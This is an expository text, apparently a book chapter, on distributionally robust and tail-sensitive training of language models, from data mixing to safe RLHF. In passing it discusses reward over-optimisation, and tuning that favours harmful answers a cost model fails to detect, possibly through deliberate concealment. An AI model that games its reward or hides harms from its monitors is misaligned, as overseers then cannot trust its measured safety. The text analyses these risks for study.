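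This method identifies an unknown group only after the group has appeared in the target data, which is too late if the first failure on that group is catastrophic. Its findings may also apply to only one target. When Liu and colleagues used the English-proficiency feature for a shift from California to South Dakota, it made no significant difference.

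## Training language models on their worst data groups

Developers of language models often know some data groups before training, because the text comes from known sources and practice problems belong to known subjects. Researchers have applied group-based DRO to pretraining and to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems such as mathematics exercises, and a program marks each attempt.

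Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, and researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 32 represents about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 32 tokens.

### Topics instead of sentences

Adding text on other topics can make a model worse at the topic a user cares about. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), a model trained on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When reviews made up 10 percent of the training text and newswire the rest, the perplexity rose to 43.

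CVaR over individual sentences made this much worse, with a perplexity above 80 at α = 20 percent. The worst fifth of the sentences can consist of garbled text unlike anything a user would write. Oren and colleagues therefore applied CVaR to topics. They sorted the sentences into ten topics by vocabulary and considered the worst mix of topics, in which any topic could be up to 1/α times as common as in the original text but the mix of sentences inside each topic stayed fixed. For example, suppose three topics make up 10, 30 and 60 percent of the text and have losses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. At α = 20 percent, the first topic can rise to at most 50 percent, so the worst mix is half the first topic and half the second, with a loss of 0.65.

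When reviews made up 10 percent of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, to about 37.5. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data but resemble restaurant reviews. Training became unstable at smaller values of the tail fraction α, so α was kept at 20 percent or higher. When α is 20 percent, a topic that makes up one sentence in a thousand can get at most 0.5 percent of the weight.

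### Loss in excess of a reference model

Topic CVaR also needed a different loss because some text is inherently unpredictable. A news story contains names and events that no model could guess, while many restaurant reviews use the same few phrases. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Newswire | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model's loss per word | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Lowest achievable loss | 4.5 | 3.4 |
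| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0.5 |

DRO on the raw loss puts as much weight as allowed on newswire, where the model can improve by only 0.1, while DRO on the excess loss favours reviews, where the model can improve by 0.5. The subtraction makes no difference to ordinary training, because with fixed topic proportions it only lowers the average loss by a constant. In DRO the proportions depend on the losses, so the amount subtracted from each topic affects training.

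The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimated it for each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on newswire and the model did worse on reviews.

A reference model may have a high loss on a group because the text is unpredictable or because the model never learned it, and subtracting its loss treats both cases the same way. If the reference model saw very little Swahili, it might have a loss of 6 where 3.5 is achievable. A new model with a loss of 6 would then have no excess loss, and Swahili would get no extra weight. For harmful behaviour, the comparison is wrong in principle. A model that gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of chemistry questions isn't acceptable just because an earlier model did the same.

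### Choosing data with group DRO

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, or domain. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on default proportions of the domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with the group DRO update on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over the whole run.
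3. Discard the proxy and train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with those average weights.

The researchers tested the method on the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. The first two steps used models of 280 million parameters and took 8 percent of the computation needed for the final model of 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points on average, and it reached the final accuracy of the model trained with default proportions in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

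Xie and colleagues reported the worst domain as well as the average. Losses are per token.

| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, default proportions | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8B, DoReMi proportions | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, default proportions | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B, DoReMi proportions | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 1B proxy, trained directly with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

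At 8B parameters, the worst domain improved by almost exactly as much as the average, so the data mixture seems to be better overall rather than sacrificing other domains for the worst one. Even the loss on ArXiv fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, so more of the mixture can go to text that helps on all domains. In the last row, the robustly trained model did worse than the ordinary one on every domain, including the worst one, which is evidence against using group DRO for its original purpose.

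### How developers choose mixtures now

DoReMi has done less well in later comparisons. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains. DoReMi had a lower average perplexity than sampling every domain equally on three of the six. On another, its average perplexity was 6.9 points higher. None of the earlier methods they tested beat equal sampling on all six. They attribute DoReMi's results to its update rule, which uses only each domain's own excess loss and so ignores how training on one domain helps or harms the others. However, they judged every method by its average over domains, which isn't what a worst-case method tries to minimise.

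Two comparisons from 2026 are mildly favourable to DoReMi. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), DoReMi averaged 36.5 percent on nine language tasks, against 35.4 for equal sampling and 37.9 for the paper's own method. In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi raised a 3B model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 25.17 to 25.62 percent, but both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. *DataFlex* also notes that DoReMi favours domains with plenty of data, the opposite of what one would want from a method meant to protect the worst group.

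Many developers now choose a data mixture by training small models on different mixtures and fitting a formula to the results. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The default is three small runs per domain plus three, or 75 runs for 24 domains. For each task, the developers fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture. They then choose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over all tasks, with a limit on how often scarce text may repeat. Since each task has its own formula, a developer could instead minimise the highest predicted excess loss across tasks without any more small runs. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) saves further computation by merging the parameters of trained models to stand in for the small runs.

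Simple rules are still common. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) call equal and proportional sampling the usual starting points. Developers of multilingual models often raise each language's share of the data to a power below 1, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With the power of 0.3 used for the model mT5, a language with 90 times as much text as another is sampled only about four times as often. This protects small languages without estimating the worst case.

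Group DRO is therefore now used mainly as a baseline, as in *CausalMix* (2026), and as a component of newer methods. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) argues that optimising domain weights directly may require processing much of the training text before the weights settle. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on group DRO to schedule domains for a model that learns from several teacher models, but adds corrections for noisy signals. This evidence comes from published research, and commercial developers may do something different.

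### Group DRO for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, researchers have defined the groups by difficulty. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, started from a standard method called GRPO, in which the model makes four attempts at each prompt. Each attempt's score is the number of standard deviations its mark falls above or below the prompt's average. If one of the four attempts is right, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

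Panaganti and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten bins by how often recent sets of eight attempts included a correct one. Bin 0 held prompts where this happened less than 10 percent of the time, and bin 9 held those where it happened at least 90 percent. To keep prompts from switching back and forth between bins, they moved a prompt only when its success rate crossed a boundary by a set margin. They tested two methods separately.

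The first method reweights the bins. It keeps a running average of each bin's loss and multiplies the scores of all attempts in the bin by a weight that grows exponentially with this average. The running average prevents a common bin from gaining weight just because it contains many prompts.

The second method varies the number of attempts per prompt between bins, in practice from about 2 to 12, while keeping the average at four. It applies a penalty for each attempt and raises the penalty whenever the average exceeds four. In theory, the noise in training is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, they should get two and six attempts, which reduces the noise by 20 percent compared with four each. The algorithm that chooses these numbers maximises the model's objective, so it helps the model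 rather than searching for a worst case, although Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary.

They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows pass@8, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% (+9.74%) | 56.14% (+10.64%) |
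| 4B | 56.31% | 63.70% (+13.13%) | 62.27% (+10.59%) |
| 8B | 62.04% | 67.60% (+8.96%) | 67.75% (+9.20%) |

The gains range from 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points and are consistent across sizes. However, each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which can make the results look better than those a developer would get by choosing the stopping point in advance.

The reweighting probably doesn't target the worst group. The four scores for a prompt always average to zero, so until the model starts to change, the main part of the loss is zero for every prompt, however often the model solves it. Differences in loss between bins come from later changes to the model and from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the experiments, most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, whose prompts the model could usually solve within eight attempts. That may well be the best use of training,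 because when all attempts at a prompt fail, every score is zero and reweighting has no effect. But it gives the hardest problems less weight than a true worst-case objective would.

### Measuring the worst group

Higher average accuracy for the same number of attempts is evidence that training used computation more efficiently, but accuracy on the worst group can still fall. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent on a group with nine tenths of the prompts and falls from 30 to 20 percent on the rest. The average rises from 57 to 65 percent, a relative gain of 14 percent, while the worst group loses a third of its correct answers.

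To show that the robust method protects the worst group, an evaluator would have to fix the groups before training and compare the lowest group accuracy on new prompts with and without the method. The difficulty bins can't serve as these groups because the model's own success rate defines them. Prompts leave bin 0 as soon as the model learns to solve them, so the bin's success rate stays low however good the model becomes.

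Panaganti and colleagues report one measurement closer to this, from what they call a toy study of the reweighting method on MATH, a set of competition problems. With one attempt per problem, worst-group accuracy was 33.9 percent for GRPO, 37.7 percent for a more standard form of group DRO and 39.6 percent for their method. This is better evidence of protection than the pass@8 table, but it comes from a single preliminary experiment. They did not systematically test the method under distribution shift, and they leave safety objectives to future work.

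When groups are small, the worst one also tends to look worse than it is. If 20 groups of 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 41 percent on average, by chance alone. An evaluator should therefore identify the worst group on one set of prompts and measure its accuracy on another.

Pass@8 is the wrong metric for safety because it counts a prompt as passed if just one of eight attempts is acceptable. If each attempt is acceptable with probability 90 percent, independently of the others, at least one of eight is almost certain to be acceptable, but all eight are acceptable only 43 percent of the time. A safety evaluation needs to measure how often all eight attempts are acceptable, or how often a single attempt fails.

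### What the choice of groups protects

Because group DRO covers only changes in the proportions of the groups, the choice of groups decides which shifts it covers.

| Groups | A shift they cover | A weakness they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | more code, fewer books | a rare topic scattered across web pages |
| Language | more users writing in Swahili | a dialect within one language |
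| Difficulty | more hard problems | a subject with both easy and hard problems |
| Harm category | more medical questions | one dangerous kind of medical question |

The last row can be the most serious. Suppose a chatbot fails on 3 percent of programming questions, 2 percent of legal questions and 1 percent of medical questions. Of the 5,000 medical test questions, 100 ask about doses for children. The chatbot fails on 40 of these and on only ten of the other 4,900. Because the overall medical failure rate is the lowest of the three, group DRO moves weight to programming. The answers about children's doses may then get worse while the reported worst-group figure improves. The worst failure rate over all mixtures of the three groups is 3 percent, but in a children's hospital where half the questions are about doses, the rate would be at least 20 percent. If those 100 questions had formed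 their own group, group DRO would have given that group most of the weight because of its 40 percent failure rate.

Splitting the groups further helps only up to a point. Xie and colleagues expect finer domains to improve DoReMi, but warn that with very fine ones DRO can put all the weight on a few bad examples, as happened with CVaR over sentences. Automatic grouping can also miss important distinctions. Clustering by vocabulary could well separate questions about children's doses from other medical questions, but it would probably not separate the earlier request to spot a phishing email from the request to write one. *RobustDebias* (2026), which aims to reduce social bias, groups sentences by whether they contain gendered or religious terms, so it could miss a stereotype expressed without such terms. A reasonable procedure is to start with the groups that matter for the application, have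 people read the failures in each one, and split a group when its failures have something in common.

Labeling data correctly by harm category is not enough, because the pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how harmful its answers are. Lowering the loss on a forum full of abuse, for example, makes the model better at producing abuse. To protect users from the worst category of harm, a developer has to grade the model's own answers and train on those grades.

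## Preference tuning with robust and tail-sensitive objectives

Most developers who train a language model on grades of its own answers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the answer people preferred tends to score higher. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed.) In the standard Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its lead in score, so a lead of 2 corresponds to 88 percent. The developer then tunes the language model, which researchers call the policy, to maximise

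average reward − β · KL(policy‖starting model).

The penalty, whose strength is β, discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The change in an answer's probability therefore determines its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

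Ordinary preference tuning assumes that the comparison data represent the users, that the fitted reward is accurate, and that average performance is what matters. Most robust versions drop only one of these assumptions.

### The KL penalty is not a KL ball

The penalty in RLHF uses the KL divergence to compare the tuned model's answers to a prompt with the starting model's answers to the same prompt. DRO with a KL ball uses it to compare two distributions of data, such as the prompts in training and the prompts in use, so the RLHF penalty is not a form of DRO.

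For example, a model might fail on 10 percent of questions about medicine doses and 0.1 percent of everything else. If dose questions go from 1 to 20 percent of prompts, its failure rate rises from 0.2 to 2.1 percent. The new mix of prompts has a KL divergence of 0.43 from the old one. But if the developer never changed the starting model, the penalty for departing from it is zero both before and after the shift.

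The two formulas have nearly the same form, which adds to the confusion. Tuning multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(reward/β), which shifts probability towards answers that score well. In robust optimization, the worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of an input by exp(loss/λ), which shifts probability towards inputs on which the model does badly.

The KL penalty gives some protection against a faulty reward model, because it keeps the policy near answers similar to the ones people compared. This protection is weak once the policy has moved far. An answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand attempts can become certain at a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, and a one-in-a-million answer can become certain at 13.8. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports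 divergences of 27 to 45 for models tuned without a KL penalty, measured when each model was at its best.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use both kinds of limit. They keep the penalty on the policy and also draw a KL ball around the equal weights of the answers in each minibatch. Their radius of 0.01 raises the average loss by only about 0.14 standard deviations if the losses are roughly normal. They tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and report improvements of 9.17 percent on GSM8K and 2.49 percent on MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Their tests don't measure harmful behaviour.

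### Uncertain preferences

Each data point in preference tuning is a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. People in another country or line of work may prefer different answers from the people who labelled the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by minimising the DPO loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. The paper defines one version using Wasserstein distance (WDPO) and one using KL divergence (KLDPO).

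WDPO and KLDPO both use approximations, because solving either problem exactly is too hard for a large model. WDPO adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point, as in the approximation for small Wasserstein balls. KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ gives more weight to the worst comparisons. In some runs, τ was 0.005. By the formula, a comparison then gets about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so a handful of comparisons can take nearly all the weight.

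In one experiment, they tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on labels that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the training mix and got much worse as the mix changed, while the performance of both robust versions varied much less. In another experiment, they tuned Llama models on preferences generated by a reward model and tested them on a public leaderboard. The table gives results for three of the leaderboard's six tests, with τ at 0.005 for the 3B model and 0.01 for the 8B model.

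| Test | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55% | 74% | 62% | 75% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8% | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 36% | 35% | 44% | 36% |

The gains on the first two tests are large, but they are gains in ability and give little evidence about users with different preferences. The 8B model trained with ordinary DPO also did worse at mathematics than the 3B one, which suggests that DPO had damaged the larger model and made it an easy baseline to beat. The emotion experiment is closer to the stated problem, although its preferences came from a formula rather than from people.

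Like other KL balls around a sample, KLDPO's ball leaves out anything missing from the data, such as a preference that no labeller expressed. Rare labels can also be mistakes, so a developer has to judge whether a surprising label is more likely to be a minority view or an error. Xu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO, by Wu and co-authors, as applying distributional robustness to noisy preference data rather than to a shift in preferences.

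#### Groups of users

If the developer knows which group each comparison comes from, group DRO applies directly. Ramesh and co-authors (2024) compute a separate DPO loss for each group and train on the group weighting that gives the highest loss. They call this group robust preference optimization (GRPO), which is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method for reasoning with the same abbreviation. As with unpredictable text, subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss may help. For example, if the members of a group disagree at random, no model can get that group's loss below log 2, or about 0.69.

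MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model for each of several sub-populations and tunes the policy to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group. If 80 percent of users give a short answer a reward of 8 and the rest give it 2, while everyone gives a longer answer 5, the short answer has the higher average reward, 6.8 against 5. The longer answer wins under the max-min rule because its lowest group reward is 5, compared with 2 for the short answer.

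Neither method by itself treats harmful preferences differently from others. If one group consists of people who want phishing emails, a model that refuses leaves that group worst off, and the max-min rule pushes the model to comply. A developer who wants to protect minority preferences therefore needs a separate limit on harm.

### Uncertain reward

Even if the comparisons represent the users, the reward model is only an estimate. Tuning makes its errors matter more, because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model's score then keeps rising after the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

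Wang and colleagues treat the rewards themselves as uncertain. For each prompt, the scores of the possible answers may change by a total of δ. They minimise the worst-case regret, whereas standard DRO would maximise the worst-case average reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same changed scores.

A prompt with three possible answers, which the reward model scores 4, 3 and 0, shows the difference between worst-case value and worst-case regret. At δ = 2, a policy that always gives the top answer has a worst-case value of 2, because that answer's true score could be 2 instead of 4. Its worst-case regret is 1, because the next answer scores 3. An error that lowers every score equally reduces the value of every policy but leaves all regrets unchanged. Regret therefore depends only on errors that could change which answer is best.

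The next table gives the probabilities, in percent, that each objective assigns to the three answers.

| δ | Best worst-case value | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 50, 50, 0 | 75, 25, 0 |
| 10 | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 40, 10 |

The value objective penalises the policy's highest probability, whichever answer has it, so it spreads probability evenly over the leading answers. The regret objective also spreads probability over several answers, but it gives more to those with higher scores.

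Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly. This condition is demanding because the failures that matter most are wrong rankings. If the answer with a score of 4 is really the worst of the three, the regret policy at δ = 2 gives it 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the value policy. Regret also doesn't measure how bad the best available answer is, so a prompt on which every likely answer does harm may add very little regret.

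A real model has far too many possible answers for an exact solution. The practical version modifies GRPO as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Set the budget for errors, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.
3. Add a bonus to each score, larger for answers that score well but have a low probability.
4. Make an ordinary GRPO update with the new scores.

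The experiment tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model, not used in the policy updates, served as a proxy for true quality. The table gives each method's highest gain on this larger model and its gain on the training reward model at the same point. PPO is an older standard algorithm for RLHF. The ensemble lowers an answer's score when several reward models score it differently.

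| Method | Gain on training reward model | Gain on evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 2.80 | 1.27 |
| Ensemble | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| DRO on value | 2.55 | 0.79 |
| Regret, simple version | 2.42 | 1.17 |
| Regret, final version | 2.53 | 1.43 |

DRO on value did worse than both ordinary methods, which supports the claim that it is too cautious here. Regret alone doesn't explain the final version's lead, because the simple regret version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, scored below GRPO. The final version spreads the bonus over several answers and lets the budget grow. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set the starting budget and tune other settings, so its scores aren't a fully independent test. It is also a learned model that agreed with the training reward model on 85.7 percent of pairs, so the two may share some errors.

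### Dangerous answers in the tail

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harm, where a higher cost means more harm. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a terrible one. If 99 answers have a cost of −10 and one has a cost of 500, the average is −4.9.

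Risk-averse RLHF, by Chaudhary and co-authors (2024), replaces the average with CVaR. It ranks sampled answers by reward, after the KL penalty, and updates the policy on the worst fraction α. The developer has to fix α before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that accepts α as an input, so an operator can choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. Each training step has four parts:

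1. Draw prompts, and draw a value of α for each.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model set to that α.
3. Predict the tail threshold t with a small second network, and give each answer the value t − max(t − reward, 0)/α.
4. Update the threshold network and the language model to raise the average value.

This is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with the signs reversed. At α = 10 percent and a threshold of 2, answers with rewards of 3 and 5 both get a value of 2, while an answer with a reward of 1 gets −8.

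The objective takes CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it is sensitive to rare answers but not to rare prompts. If one prompt in a thousand always leads to a loss of 50 and the others always lead to a loss of 0, the average CVaR is 0.05 at every α. Pooling the answers across prompts before taking CVaR gives 5 at α = 1 percent. A developer worried about an unusual kind of request should pool answers across prompts or treat that kind of request as a separate group.

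Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further experiments on models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the small model's results on a safety task with 19 categories of harm. Each entry is the average cost over the worst 20 or worst 80 percent of answers, so lower is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.83 | 2.38 |
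| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α equal to the tested share | −8.58 | −9.21 |
| Adjustable model | −8.54 | −9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches models trained separately for each α, although it wasn't trained at 20 or 80 percent. The model trained at 10 percent beats the one trained at 90 percent in both columns, so on this measure there seems to be little reason to choose a larger α. Any reason would have to be greater helpfulness, but these scores measure only cost, so a model that refuses every request could do well on them.

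On film reviews, where the reward is positive sentiment, the model trained at 10 percent scored higher than the model trained at 90 percent on the worst 20 percent of answers (0.66 versus 0.29) but lower on the worst 80 percent (0.79 versus 0.89). The standard deviations are about 0.25 over five runs, so only the difference on the worst 20 percent is reasonably clear.

### A dominance constraint that the tail can escape

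In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to improve the whole distribution of costs. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if they are no more likely to exceed any given level, or equivalently, if every quantile is at least as low. If the new policy achieves this relative to the starting model, its average cost, its CVaR at every α and all its spectral risk measures are also at least as low.

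Their method, called RAD, doesn't enforce this condition directly. Writing Q(u) for the cost at quantile u, it requires

∫ max(Q_start(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvement at each quantile where the new policy is better and counts every quantile where it is worse as zero, so the constraint can hold while the extreme tail gets worse. If the starting model has a cost of 0 on every answer, and the new policy has a cost of −12 on 99 percent of answers and 500 on the other 1 percent, the integral is 0.99 × 12 ≈ 11.9. This satisfies the constraint with the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, even though the CVaR at 1 percent has risen from 0 to 500.

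The unweighted version of this constraint is weaker than the one it replaces. The reduction in average cost equals the total improvement minus the total deterioration, so any policy that lowers the average cost by κ also satisfies the new constraint. The reverse isn't true, since Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would reject the policy in the example, which has an average cost of −6.9.

RAD can also weight the quantiles, for instance by counting only the worst 10 percent as CVaR does, but the constraint can still hold while the risk rises. In the same example, nine tenths of that tail improves by 12, so the weighted integral is 10.8 and the constraint holds, while CVaR at 10 percent rises from 0 to 39. In Chittepu and colleagues' theory, the risk is sure to fall by κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. They say the deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training.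 A developer could enforce this by putting a second limit on the deteriorating quantiles, or could constrain CVaR itself.

During training, the policy gives two answers to each prompt, and the algorithm pools their costs to estimate the quantiles. In the unweighted version, each answer gets a bonus roughly proportional to the number of improved quantiles at or above its cost. An answer whose cost is above all of them gets no bonus, however high the cost. The algorithm strengthens the bonus when the policy violates the constraint and weakens it when the policy more than satisfies the constraint.

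Chittepu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons of helpfulness and harm, and ran each method three times. They used the cost model to classify answers as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% ± 5 |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% ± 10 |
| RAD, CVaR weights (worst 10%) | 97% ± 0 |
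| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 |

The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF, but the versions with equal weights and VaR weights didn't. The CVaR version's CVaR at 10 percent was also clearly lower than Safe RLHF's, so the escape in the example didn't happen at that level. The worst 0.1 percent could still have deteriorated without this figure showing it. The CVaR version's average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, as expected when the objective concentrates on the tail.

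The CVaR version also gave up some helpfulness. The reward model scored its answers above Safe RLHF's less often than those of most other versions. The VaR version and one with linearly increasing weights had the same problem. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and nearly as safe as the CVaR version, so it was the better compromise in this test. The same reward model was used for tuning and for judging helpfulness, so these comparisons may favour answers that exploit its errors.

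### Harms that the cost model scores as mild

All these methods define the tail by the learned model's scores, so an answer is in the tail only if the model scores it badly. A polite, confident answer that recommends a lethal dose of a medicine may get a low cost because nothing in it resembles the harmful examples in the training comparisons. CVaR then counts it among the good answers. Reducing α doesn't help, because it restricts the tail to fewer answers with higher costs.

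A cost model might detect 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of answers are harmful, it flags 2.8 percent of all answers, and 71 percent of those are false alarms. Training on the flagged tail would then mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless answers. Even if training removed every flagged answer, about 0.2 percent of answers would still be harmful, but the cost model would give them good scores, so the measured tail would show no harm.

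Tuning may also increase the share of harms that the cost model misses. If the reward model gives a high score to a kind of harmful answer that the cost model fails to detect, the objective favours that kind of answer. This can happen without any intent by the language model, and deliberate concealment would make it worse.

Chittepu and colleagues judged safety on BeaverTails with the same cost model they had used for tuning. Liu and colleagues also evaluated mainly with learned reward and cost models, which they list as a limitation. They also had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, score the answers for safety. Their adjustable model beat the untuned one in every comparison on the safety task. At α = 20 percent, the model trained for that α won 56 percent of comparisons against the adjustable one. The gains over the untuned model therefore don't come only from quirks of the cost model.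 But win rates are weak evidence about the worst answers, and two learned judges can miss the same harm.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people score several answers to each prompt and average the worst scores. This tests the tail better, provided people also see answers that the cost model approved. If 0.2 percent of approved answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains two harmful answers on average, and about 13 percent of such samples contain none. Reviewers who saw only the answers to which the model gave the highest costs would never find these harms, however many reviewers there were.

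### Tests on harms outside the training data

Most of the experiments changed something other than the harms. Xu and colleagues tested a 1B Llama model on five quality scores, three of which they hadn't used in training, and both robust versions beat DPO on all five. The scores included helpfulness, coherence and honesty, so the experiment tested new preferences rather than new harms. Jin and colleagues changed the style and difficulty of mathematics problems, and Wang and colleagues changed the reward model that judged the answers.

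Chittepu and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini compared two answers to each prompt and chose the less harmful one. Each row compares a version of RAD with Safe RLHF.

| Version of RAD | RAD less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
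| VaR weights | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR weights | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Exponential weights | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power weights | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The version with power weights, which rise with the square of the quantile, led most clearly, by about 10 points with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points over three runs. The CVaR version led by less than 4 points, with standard deviations of 7 to 8, so its advantage on BeaverTails doesn't clearly carry over. Equal weights gave no advantage. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from having any safety constraint. Safe RLHF was less harmful than the starting model on 68.1 percent of prompts and more harmful on 11.5 percent. For the CVaR version, the figures were 72.9 and 11.4 percent.

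This is useful evidence that weighting the tail can help on unfamiliar requests, but it doesn't measure tail risk. A win means only that one answer was less harmful than the other, so both could be dangerous or both harmless. To measure the tail, an evaluator would have to sample many answers to each HarmBench prompt and grade how harmful the worst ones are, using a judge that wasn't used in the tuning.

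## Agents that act over many steps

We can grade a chatbot's answer on its own, but an AI agent that books travel or edits code takes many actions, and its loss adds up over all of them. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, about 63 percent of 100-step tasks will contain at least one.

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a loss for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. For a language-model agent, the state usually has to include the whole record of the task so far. A policy picks the action in each state. To minimise the average total loss, a designer can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task, choosing in each state the action with the lowest sum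 of immediate loss and average later loss. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, whereas it can if the objective is CVaR.

### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total loss over the whole task. Nested CVaR applies the measure at every step, working backward. It takes the CVaR of the last step's loss, adds that value to the loss of the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the general recursion, which also allows other one-step risk measures.

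*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small problem in which the two differ. Its numbers, converted to losses, could describe an agent updating a database. In 90 percent of tasks nothing goes wrong and the loss is 0. In the other 10 percent the agent encounters a fault. It can then stop and call a person, for a loss of 2, or attempt a repair, for a loss of 1 with probability 90 percent and 4 with probability 10 percent.

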